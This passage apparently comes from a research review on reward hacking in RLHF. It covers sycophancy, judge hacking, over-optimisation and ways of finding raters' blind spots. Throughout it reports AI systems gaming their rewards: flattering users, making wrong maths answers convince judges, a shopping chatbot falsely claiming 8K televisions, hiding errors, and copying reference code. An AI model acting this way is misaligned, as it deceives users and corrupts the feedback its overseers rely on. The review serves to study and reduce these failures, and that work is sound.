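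The flattery was visible, as in Williams and colleagues' therapy setting, but a thumbs up doesn't record whether the advice turned out well. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A rating given immediately can't reflect later consequences, even if the scale has more options.

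The episode is the best evidence here from a real product, but it isn't an experiment. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish a version of the model trained without the user ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed to the flattery. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model intended to manipulate anyone, and a reward for agreeable answers is enough to explain its behavior.

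### Language models as raters

Cheating on an automatic scorer is a different problem from misleading people. Wen and colleagues mention a simulated boat that scored points by going in circles and hitting the same target, and a summarising system that scored well with barely readable summaries. Anyone who looked at either would have noticed the problem. Reports from 2026 also describe frontier models cheating on automatic scorers, but people may not share the flaws in a scoring program.

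A language model can rate text automatically, but a fluent argument can mislead it, as it can a person. Using language models as raters also makes experiments much cheaper, so researchers can compare many raters, though people may not share the models' weaknesses.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a 4-billion-parameter model answer school mathematics problems, judge its answers without seeing the correct solutions, and train on its own verdicts. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the judge's acceptance rate did not become inflated.

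The errors also misled judges not used in training. A Llama model accepted 57% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 48% before training, and a Gemma model accepted 92%, up from 76%. The wrong answers Gemma accepted were shorter than before, so the trained model hadn't simply learned to write more.

Accuracy was low because Zhou had made the model answer in a format that suppressed its reasoning. This matters because the gap between acceptance and accuracy depends on how many wrong answers there are:

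gap = (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate − accuracy × false negative rate

If 20% of answers are right, the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the model's accuracy can't exceed 80 points, even if the judge accepts everything. When Zhou let the model reason normally, the model was about 84% accurate before training, and the gap after training was only about 9 points. No such gap appeared on TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions where the model started at 89% accuracy. Training on a rater's verdicts is therefore most dangerous when the model is usually wrong and the rater can't tell.

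Zhou also changed the judge's blind spot directly. The judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was told to redo the calculation without having to commit to a result first, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. Its verdict was still either accept or reject, so in this case the improvement came from a better-informed rater rather than finer feedback.

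#### Comparing better and worse judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested eight judges in twelve pairings with small policies. The reward was a graded score based on how strongly the judge favoured "yes" over "no" when asked if the final answer was correct. In one example, the policy worked through a problem correctly until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. The judge accepted the answer, although anyone who checked the sum would have found the mistake.

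Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 4 points in any pairing, but the judges' acceptance rate rose in all eleven pairings where Wang recorded it. These are the results for a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which answered 33% of the problems correctly before this training:

| Judge | Ranks a right answer above a wrong one | Acceptance before and after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
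| OLMo-2, 1B | 76% of the time | 62% to 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74% | 68% to 100% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84% | 57% to 91% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 89% | 47% to 58% | 33% |

With the weakest judges, the policy became much worse while its acceptance rate reached 100%. With the strongest, acceptance rose by 11 points and accuracy didn't change. Yet all the judges ranked right answers above wrong ones most of the time. A judge can therefore be useful for grading a model's existing answers and still be a bad reward, because training makes the wrong answers it accepts more common.

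Rewarding correct answers raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The judges may therefore have had little to do with its failure to improve, though that doesn't explain why it got so much worse under the weak judges.

Some researchers expect exploitation to be worst when the rater is less capable than the policy. Wang's results neither confirm this nor rule it out. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the policy they rated, and the smaller judge solved almost as many problems as its policy did. In two comparisons that Wang had planned in advance, the policy that was further behind its judge exploited that judge sooner, which is the opposite of what those researchers expect. But twelve pairings were too few to separate the effect of the judge's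 ability from the effect of the gap between judge and policy.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a stronger model against a weaker judge and reported less reward hacking when two copies of the stronger model argued in front of the judge.

When a better judge seems to reduce exploitation, the reduction isn't always easy to verify. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) studied tasks where there is no answer to check. Policies trained with judges that didn't reason before scoring showed severe reward hacking. Policies trained with reasoning judges also reached almost the highest possible reward, but their scores from a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, rose as well, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps. The responses may have really improved, or the policies may have found something that impressed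 both judges, as Zhou's wrong answers did. Comparing the two judges' scores can't distinguish these possibilities, since both judges are language models.

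## Whether coarser feedback makes exploitation worse or milder

Wen and colleagues suggested testing whether finer feedback would be harder for a model to exploit. It might be, because a coarse signal misses more. But a coarse signal also gives a policy no further reward once its output passes, while a finely graded signal keeps rewarding more of whatever the rater likes, even when more of it does harm.

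### Where the learner stops

Both effects appear in the earlier example, where a policy splits 10 units of effort between a visible and a hidden quality, and the true value is √visible + √hidden. A finely graded score for the visible quality pushed the policy from a 5/5 split, worth 4.47, to 10/0.

Suppose the rater instead approves any output with √visible of at least 2.5. A learner at 5/5 falls just short, because √5 is about 2.24. It gets approval by moving to 6.25/3.75, where the true value is 4.44, and gains nothing by going further.

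Now suppose the visible score is finely graded again, but the rater objects when hidden effort falls below 2. The rater then has a dead zone for the hidden quality instead of a blind spot. Shifting effort from the hidden quality to the visible one still raises the score, so the learner goes to the edge of the dead zone, with 8 units of effort on the visible quality and 2 on the hidden one. The true value there is 4.24.

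| Feedback | Learner stops at | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Graded visible score | 10/0 | 3.16 |
| Approval if √visible ≥ 2.5 | 6.25/3.75 | 4.44 |
| Approval if √visible ≥ 3 | 9/1 | 4.00 |
| Graded visible score, objection if hidden < 2 | 8/2 | 4.24 |
| Graded visible score, objection if hidden < 0.5 | 9.5/0.5 | 3.79 |

Coarseness therefore helps when it limits the reward for a visible gain and hurts when it hides a loss. Both effects depend on where the threshold is. A very low pass mark also removes the incentive to improve, since a learner that already passes at 2/8 gets no extra reward for moving to 5/5, which would be better.

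Real outputs vary in quality, so the learner won't stop exactly at the pass mark. If √visible varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.25, a policy at 6.25/3.75 passes only half the time, while one at 8/2 passes 91% of the time and one at 10/0 passes 99.6%. Overshooting therefore still raises approval, though moving from 8/2 to 10/0 adds only 9 percentage points and lowers true value by 1.08. This variation lets a learner detect small improvements from yes-or-no answers, but it also restores some of the incentive to exaggerate.

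### Over-optimisation

In standard RLHF, a reward model turns the rater's coarse answers into a graded score with no pass mark. Training raises that score, but past some point true quality stops rising with it and may fall, which researchers call over-optimisation.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation using a large "gold" reward model in place of the human rater. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

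They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The gold score R then followed

R = d(α − βd)

and with reinforcement learning it followed

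R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. In both cases the gold score first rises and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score of 1 at d = 2, which means choosing from about 150 responses. It would return to its starting level at d = 4, but that takes about 24 million responses.

More comparisons and larger reward models gave better gold scores. A larger policy did not over-optimise more. A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked like stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

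The gold model's labels recorded only which response was better, and the gold score still fell. Coarse feedback alone therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation, because the policy trains on the reward model's graded score. Removing the reward model doesn't prevent it either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods.

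Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation risks fitting the reward model's errors. By this formula, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain by only about 25%. The law held for noisy labels as well as perfect ones. The growth with √K is in dispute, however, since *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a different expression for the best possible gain.

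The theoretical paper *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that maximises an imperfect reward. In this model, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the reward contains an astronomical number of bits about what people want. But even a reward with few bits can improve outcomes if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. If coarse feedback gives a reward model less information, developers should optimise against that reward model less.

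### What a pass mark changes

If a reward model's score were just true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would keep rising with the score, only more slowly. The fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from another kind of error. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that errors among the highest-scoring responses cause most of the harm, because strong optimisation makes the policy produce mostly those responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if rare errors can be large enough, a policy can get unlimited reward while being no more useful than the model it started from, even with a KL penalty. The reward models they tested did not appear to have such errors.

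A pass–fail reward of 0 or 1 can't be wrong by more than one point. It also treats all approved outputs alike, which limits how far the policy can move towards a particular flaw. Suppose 50% of a model's outputs are rejects, 49% are sound and 1% are faulty, and a reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2 respectively. With the usual KL penalty at a weight of β = 0.1, the best policy produces faulty outputs 99.8% of the time. If the reward is instead 1 for both sound and faulty outputs and 0 for rejects, sound and faulty outputs become more common by the same factor, so faulty ones make up at most 2% of the total, however weak the penalty.

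This protection depends on the model already producing sound outputs that pass. If only 0.1% of its outputs are sound and 1% are fakes that pass, training on the pass–fail reward leads to a model whose outputs are about 91% fakes. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast programs for graphics processors, reports a similar problem, in which a weak model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve. When the model couldn't write a correct program of its own, these copies were probably the only outputs that earned a reward.

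The training algorithm can make the difference between graded and pass–fail rewards larger. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm for language models, samples several responses to a prompt and gives each an advantage of

A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

If four of eight responses score 0.90 and the other four score 0.91, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as if four had failed and four had passed. A graded reward can therefore keep training the model at full strength on differences that nobody would notice.

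With a pass–fail reward, updates shrink as the pass rate rises above half. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that if k of G responses pass, the size of the update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. For eight responses, this is 0.5 when four pass, 0.33 when seven pass, and zero when all eight pass or all eight fail, so a weak model can learn nothing about a hard task from a pass–fail reward.

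### Experiments that made rewards coarser

Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discretizing Reward Models* that reward models are too sensitive. On a prompt asking for the name of a 2019 Wimbledon winner, one leading reward model scored Novak Djokovic at −1.3 and Robert Farah at −19.3, although both won titles that year. It scored Jack Sock, who did not, at −18.8, slightly above Farah.

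Their method adds a dead zone to the reward. It scores each response several times, with small random parts of the reward model switched off, to measure how much the score varies. It then groups responses whose scores are probably close enough to count as equal and gives each group a single whole-number reward.

To test whether grouping the scores reduces exploitation, they built reward models with a known flaw. In one set of preference data, 90% of the pairs favoured responses that followed instructions and 10% favoured responses with hedging words such as "possibly"; in another, the split was 80–20. Policies trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions and then worse. By the end, one answered a riddle with sentences full of "possibly". Grouping the scores reduced the hedging and preserved most of the improvement in following instructions.

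Clipping the most extreme scores is a simpler way to limit a reward. It worked well with the 90–10 data but was "disastrous" with the 80–20 data. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that when the flaw carries more weight, clipping may remove the reward for following instructions instead of the reward for hedging.

With four existing reward models, grouping improved 10 of 24 results by more than one standard deviation and made none clearly worse. But each result came from only three runs, so a serious failure could go undetected. In one setting, a single failed run lowered the average mathematics score from 51.6 to 33.4, but the scores varied so much that this drop did not count as a clear loss. All the policies started from the same 8-billion-parameter model.

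Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, compared a graded and a pass–fail reward for factual accuracy. The graded reward, VeriScore, is the share of a response's claims that retrieved documents support. The pass–fail reward is 1 if another language model finds no contradiction between the response and the documents, and 0 otherwise. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter model, with AlpacaEval measuring the general quality of its answers:

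| Training reward | False claims in long answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Pass–fail | 37.5% | 53.9 |

The model trained on VeriScore raised its score by adding true but irrelevant facts or making statements too general to be wrong. The model trained on the pass–fail reward mostly dropped its false claims. In biographies, its average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

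The two rewards differ in more than coarseness. When Chen and colleagues made VeriScore coarser by turning it into a pass–fail reward with a threshold of 0.5, general quality still suffered. A threshold doesn't remove the incentive to pad. A response with four supported claims out of ten fails, but adding three irrelevant true claims brings it to seven out of thirteen, which passes.

In a cleaner test, the same language model served as checker but rated accuracy from 0 to 10 instead of pass or fail. The policy then exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles, so the finer scale made exploitation worse here. But the pass–fail reward could also go wrong. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weaker, the policy gave very short, uninformative answers, which rarely contradict anything.

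In *Echo-N1* (2025), which trained models for empathetic conversation, discrete rewards worked better than continuous ones but only delayed reward hacking.

A coarser or capped reward may also help for reasons unrelated to exploitation. In simulated robot control, *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) found that capping one penalty prevented performance from collapsing. Without the cap, rare high-speed movements produced extreme values that the algorithm could not predict well. Better performance under a cap therefore does not by itself show that the policy had been exploiting the reward.

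### When a coarse reward does harm

*Coverage, Not Targeting* (2026) trained an agent on tasks with many steps. A pass–fail reward lowered its average score from 0.52 before training to 0.48, while a graded reward raised it to 0.56. A three-level reward (0, 0.5 and 1) kept 96% of the graded reward's advantage over pass–fail. The middle level helped because it distinguished between attempts at tasks where every attempt would have failed under pass–fail.

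Other results also suggest that a few levels are enough. In *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025), rewards with two, four, six and eight levels led to average scores between 64.8 and 65.2. In *CoRPO* (2025), using four levels instead of a scale from 0 to 10 raised the average score on familiar tasks from 0.37 to 0.56. These studies measured task performance, so they provide little evidence about hidden qualities.

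A badly placed cap can stop learning. *SHIFT* (2026) tried to improve a video generator with a reward squeezed between 0 and 1, but most scores were so close to one end that the differences between videos nearly vanished and training stalled. According to *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), a cap set too low stops improvement too early, and one set too high has no effect. A fixed cap also may not suit every prompt, because a good score for one may be a poor score for another. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) therefore compares each response's score with that of a reference response to the same prompt and puts the difference through the S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve. A response 1 point above the reference gets a reward of 0.73, while one 5 points above gets only 0.99.

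Even when feedback has only two levels, the choice of which answers pass can change what a model learns. If a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report that such rewards often make models more likely to give wrong answers and worse at judging their own confidence. They had the model state its confidence, then subtracted the squared difference between that confidence and the result (1 or 0) from the reward. Under this rule, the same guess averages 0.04 if the model states 20% confidence and −0.6 if it states 100%.

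Chen and colleagues dealt with the same problem without adding any reward levels, by counting "I don't know" as a pass. On one set of short factual questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the model declined to answer about 55% of the time. But a model that declined every question would get the full reward, so the KL penalty has to prevent that.

### More levels or more qualities

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that compressing a complex goal into one number invites exploitation, and that finer supervision reduces it. This need not conflict with the results that favour pass–fail rewards, because "finer" has two meanings. A 0–10 scale adds levels to a judgement the rater already makes. The survey mainly recommends judging more qualities separately, or judging each part of a response, which can expose something the rater previously missed.

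*From SFT to RL* (2026) trained a model to find vulnerabilities in code. When the reward depended only on whether the model labelled code correctly as safe or vulnerable, the model learned to call nearly everything safe. Training was more stable when a judge also checked whether the model had identified the cause of the vulnerability. Scoring the original labels from 0 to 10 would not have added this information.

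Even a detailed checklist, or rubric, can omit qualities that matter. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a medical model on such a rubric, with a strong model checking each item. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same kind without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model could satisfy the listed items while becoming less precise, relevant or concise.

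Listed qualities can suffer too if they compete. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some parts of a checklist score fell systematically as the total rose. When the reward is a sum, a response can make up for missing a critical item by satisfying easier ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses this by grouping items that must all be satisfied before any of them counts. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) instead discounts helpfulness above a threshold and adds a further penalty when harmlessness falls below a threshold. This treats gains coarsely and harms sharply, in line with the effort example, but it can protect only the qualities that someone scores.

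### After the outputs pass

In the effort example, the learner stops when it reaches the pass mark, but a real policy keeps training on other prompts and other rewards. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that, late in one training run, all eight responses received full marks on 41.2% of prompts. On those prompts, the checklist no longer distinguished between the responses, but a length penalty or another part of the reward still could.

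The effect on a hidden quality at that stage depends on whether it competes with the remaining rewards. If only the KL penalty remains, it pulls the policy back towards its starting point. If a length penalty remains, it may favour responses that leave out something the rater does not check. For example, a translation system could keep its rater's approval and earn a higher reward by dropping a clause from every long sentence.

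Training can also do harm before most outputs pass. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using a rule to check its answers. After some initial improvement, the model kept improving on easy questions but got worse at hard ones. The rule could detect wrong answers to hard questions, but the average reward could hide the decline.

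## Ways to find and reduce a rater's blind spots

Changing the number of rating levels doesn't help with a quality that raters can't judge at all. To protect that quality, a developer first has to find out that raters miss it. Ordinary ratings won't reveal this, because raters don't mark outputs down for faults they don't notice.

### Planting faults and counting what raters accept

A developer can test raters by adding faults on purpose. Suppose a bilingual editor confirms that a set of translated pages is accurate and well written, then makes copies that contain either clumsy phrases or reversed meanings, such as a missing "not". Raters who can't read the source judge a mixture of altered and unaltered pages, and nobody sees two versions of the same page. With 200 ratings of each version, the results might look like this:

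| Faults planted per page | Acceptance with clumsy phrases | Acceptance with reversed meanings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 88% | 91% |
| 3 | 85% | 89% |
| 10 | 42% | 90% |
| 30 | 3% | 88% |

Acceptance hardly changes in either column up to three faults per page. Beyond that, raters start to reject the clumsy pages but still accept pages with thirty reversed meanings, so they have a dead zone for clumsiness and a blind spot for adequacy. A test that stopped at three faults per page would not have shown this difference.

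The two-standard-error test can detect a drop of about 7 percentage points from 90% with 200 ratings of each version. Detecting a 1-point drop would take about 7,500 ratings of each. The smaller drop may be worth looking for, because a reward model that reads the source could learn from it.

Each planted fault should change only one quality. If the editor reverses a meaning and also garbles the English, raters will reject the page for its English but appear to be checking its adequacy. The unaltered pages are needed for comparison, because a rater who rejects 60% of all pages at random will reject 60% of the faulty ones without noticing any fault.

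McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors also checked that a language model failed to find each bug at least once in three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this.

Contractors from the pool that helped train ChatGPT then reviewed the programs. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each review, yet they caught far fewer of the planted bugs than language models did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to short reviews, and also to gaps in the contractors' knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

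The researchers also used bugs that raters had already noticed in ChatGPT's ordinary output. These bugs were more natural, but easier to find and less severe. Because a person had caught each one, they could not reveal a kind of fault that all raters miss.

### Comparing with a fixed version

To stop unnoticed losses from adding up, a developer can keep an old version of the model and have raters compare each new version with it.

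The effect of the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting model also depends on which model is used as the reference. In the earlier example, 1% of a model's outputs hide a fault and score 1 point higher than the rest, and the penalty has weight β = 0.5. If the developer always measures the penalty from the original model, the best policy produces faulty outputs about 7% of the time, however many rounds of training follow. If the developer instead measures it from the latest model, the odds of a faulty output can grow by a factor of e² each round. The share of faulty outputs then rises to 7% after one round, 36% after two and 80% after three.

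The penalty limits even changes that no rater can perceive, because it depends on output probabilities, not raters' opinions. For the same reason, it limits improvements as well as faults.

A fixed reference can also show whether raters have become stricter. Suppose they approved 80% of a model's answers at launch, and a year later the same raters approve 75% of its successor's answers but only 65% of the old model's. Their standards have risen, and the successor is better even though its approval rate is lower than the old model's was at launch. McAleese and colleagues relied on side-by-side comparisons for a related reason. People's ratings are more consistent within one comparison than across separate ones.

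The developer should still ask about each quality separately. After a year of changes, a large gain in fluency may outweigh an obvious loss of tone, and raters who give only an overall preference will choose the new version. No choice of reference will help raters notice a difference that falls in a blind spot.

### Giving raters a critic

Checking a specific complaint is often easier than finding the problem unaided. One of McAleese and colleagues' examples is a program that should open files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir", but checks whether the file's path starts with that text. This works for ordinary files, so a rater who tried a few would probably approve the program. The critic, a language model trained to find faults in answers, flagged that a folder with a similar name would also pass. A rater can confirm this in a minute by trying "/safedir2".

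McAleese and colleagues trained their critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF, mostly on programs with planted bugs. Contractors compared critiques without knowing who wrote them, and on natural bugs they preferred CriticGPT's to a human's in 63% of cases. They preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT to those by people working alone in 60% of cases.

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial ones much more often than people did. People who edited its drafts fell in between. Critiques that made more claims generally caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. The researchers could adjust this balance by searching for longer or shorter critiques, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

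A critic's false alarms can outweigh its benefit if raters trust it too much. Suppose that 10 of 100 programs are faulty, and a rater working alone catches 4 of them and wrongly rejects 2 sound ones, mislabeling 8 programs in total. Now suppose a critic flags 8 of the faulty programs but also flags 27 sound ones. A rater who accepts every flag catches twice as many faulty programs but mislabels 29 programs in total.

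The researchers also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, they asked people to recheck the answer with its critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique, the figure was 6%. The comparison favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. If it had flagged a quarter of all the answers, those with confirmed problems would make up 6% of the total, the same share the second rater found, but people would not have had to reread the other three-quarters.

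In a harder test, contractors had twenty minutes to decide which of two solutions to a competition problem was correct, without running either. An early version of the critic did not significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect the comparison was unfair, because they had sampled many attempts to get a correct solution but only one critique of each. Even so, the result shows that a critic adds little when it can't detect the fault either. This is a particular risk when the critic resembles the model it criticises, and CriticGPT started from the same trained model as the version of ChatGPT in the study.

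McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on the improved ratings, so they don't know whether those ratings would have produced a better model. They warn that a critic may remove some of the raters' biases and add consistent ones of its own. A policy could then learn to exploit the critic.

In a debate, a second model can answer the criticism before the rater decides. Early experiments on such methods mostly used multiple-choice questions about short science-fiction stories that the judges had not read. The 2026 study of debate training found less reward hacking when a weaker model judged the arguments. Instead of using a critic, raters can also commit to their own answer first, as Zhou's judge did, but this works only for problems they can solve.

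### Waiting for the consequences

If someone asks a shopping chatbot for an 8K television and rates the conversation right away, the rating will depend on whether they believe what the chatbot told them. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens if raters learn how the purchase turned out before they rate the conversation.

Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so the researchers simulated them. The chatbot talks to a simulated customer, the customer decides what to buy, and a language model then describes the outcome. The rater says which of two conversations was better only after seeing the outcomes. The chatbot's statements must not affect how well the product performs in the simulation, or the chatbot could improve the outcome by praising the product.

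The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase by a simple rule:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the required feature
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid

A 7-billion-parameter model was trained with each kind of feedback, with a larger language model as both the rater and the simulator. With immediate feedback, the average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average purchase score was −0.71. In one conversation, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. With feedback after the simulated outcome, the average rating was 0.41 and the average purchase score was 0.18. The purchase score was still positive, at 0.12, when the smaller model simulated the outcomes itself, so the simulation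 did not have to be especially good.

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, half with a version trained on immediate feedback and half with one trained on hindsight:

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
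| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they found out what they had bought. A company comparing the chatbots by immediate ratings would have had no reason to choose the more honest one.

The people in this study tested the finished chatbots but did not supply the training feedback, so it is unclear how well hindsight works with human raters. The task also suits the method unusually well, because the simulated outcome directly revealed the fact the customer could not check. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so hindsight would not have exposed a chatbot's false claim that no television was suitable.

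Many consequences also take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much a rater can miss by seeing only the first N steps of what follows. If each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, and the value of a step varies over a range D, the events left out can change the difference between two outcomes by at most

γ^(N+1) D / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and D = 1, this is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. The guarantee concerns only how far ahead the simulation runs. A simulation of a patient following translated instructions could cover years and still be useless if it left out side effects.

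### Working out what the rater believed

If raters can't be shown more, the learning algorithm may be able to correct for their mistakes. People who watched OpenAI's simulated robot hand approved of it because they thought it was holding the object, when it was only blocking the camera's view. An algorithm that modeled this mistake could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to blocking the view.

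When Lang and colleagues gave a learner the exact beliefs of their simulated raters, it chose the right action in three of the four software-installation cases. In the fourth, a CUDA case where the ratings left the true values ambiguous, the learner still hid errors. They also constructed an example in which some values that fit the ratings lead to worse behaviour than standard RLHF does.

A wrong model of the rater can undo the correction altogether. Return to the trusting rater, who thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failed installation and therefore values it at −0.4. Assume that the developer knows that skipping the installation is worth 0, a success 6 and a failure with a visible error −2, and wants to infer the value of a hidden failure. Dividing −0.4 by the chance that the rater assigns to a hidden failure gives the answer:

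| Developer's guess at the rater's suspicion | Inferred value of a hidden failure | Average value of hiding errors | Learned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (correct) | −4 | 1 | Show errors |
| 20% | −2 | 2 | Either |
| 80% | −0.5 | 2.75 | Hide errors |

Showing errors is worth 2 on average, since half of all attempts succeed. If the developer thinks the rater is much more suspicious than the rater really is, the developer will take the rater's mild dislike of an empty log as evidence that hidden failures hardly matter. Any estimate of the rater's suspicion above 20% teaches the policy to hide errors, as standard RLHF would have done. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) similarly concludes that the benefit of modelling beliefs depends on how accurate the estimates are, in a related problem where the learner can't see the full situation.

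It is also unrealistic to suppose that a rater assigns a probability to every possible course of events behind a log of thousands of lines. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Patrick Forré assume instead that raters think in terms of a few features and judge an output by adding them up. For a translation, this might be

rating = w₁ × believed fluency + w₂ × believed adequacy

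The true value applies the same weights to the actual fluency and adequacy. The learner therefore tries to infer the weights from the ratings and then applies them to the actual fluency and adequacy.

Suppose a rater who can't read the source language assumes that fluent translations are accurate. The rater gives a translation 16 if its fluency and adequacy both seem to deserve 8, and 12 if both seem to deserve 6. Weights of 1 on fluency and 1 on adequacy fit these ratings, but so do weights of 2 and 0, which would mean that the rater doesn't care about adequacy. The developer can find out which weights are right by adding a translation from a language the rater can read. If its fluency is 8, its adequacy is 2 and its rating is 10, only weights of 1 and 1 fit all three ratings. Lang and Forré prove that there is no ambiguity if the combinations of features that the rater believes in can be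 scaled and added to produce every combination that can actually occur.

The weights show how much the rater cares about adequacy, but the learner still needs a way to measure adequacy in translations that the rater can't check. Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a large pretrained model to supply both the actual features and the rater's beliefs about them. They prove that the model's features needn't match the rater's concepts exactly, as long as those concepts are weighted sums of the features. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is theoretical and includes no experiments.

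A more flexible model can also leave more ambiguity about what the rater wants. In one of their examples, a robot hand moves around a grid of four squares that contains a button, and the rater, watching from below, can't tell the top row from the bottom. If the learner assumes that rotating or mirroring the scene doesn't change its value, it can work out what the rater wants from the ratings. Without that assumption, it might give a bonus for pressing the button in one position and an equal penalty for pressing it in the mirror-image position. The two look the same from below, so the bonus and penalty cancel in every rating.

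### Raters who miss different things

A developer can also combine raters with different abilities. One might read the source language, another might know the medicine the text describes, and a third might test whether a reader can follow the instructions. If each misses 30% of faults independently of the others, together they will miss only 2.7%.

Adding raters helps much less when they share a blind spot. Suppose 20% of faults are invisible to every rater, and each rater independently misses one in eight of the rest, for a total of 30%. Two raters together would miss about 21% of faults, and a hundred would still miss 20%. Training on such a panel's ratings will favour the faults that no rater can see.

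These figures assume that a single objection is enough to reject an output, since a majority vote would overrule the one rater who can read the source. But false alarms add up under this rule. If ten raters each wrongly and independently reject 5% of good translations, the panel will reject about 40% of them. It is better to have raters object only to what they are competent to judge, or to use their objections to decide which outputs need a closer look.

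A developer can estimate how many faults two raters miss in a document by comparing the faults they find, much as ecologists estimate animal populations by catching and marking animals. If one rater finds 30 faults, another finds 20 and 10 are on both lists, the second has found a third of the first one's faults. The second rater's 20 faults are therefore probably about a third of the total, which gives 60. The raters have found 40 different faults, so about 20 remain. But if the document also contains 40 mistranslations that neither rater can perceive, these won't appear on either list and the estimate will still be 60.

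Different people or models can share blind spots. Zhou found that training against one judge also made wrong answers more convincing to judges from two other model families. Varying what raters can see or test is probably more useful than varying the raters themselves.

### Faults that nobody thought to plant

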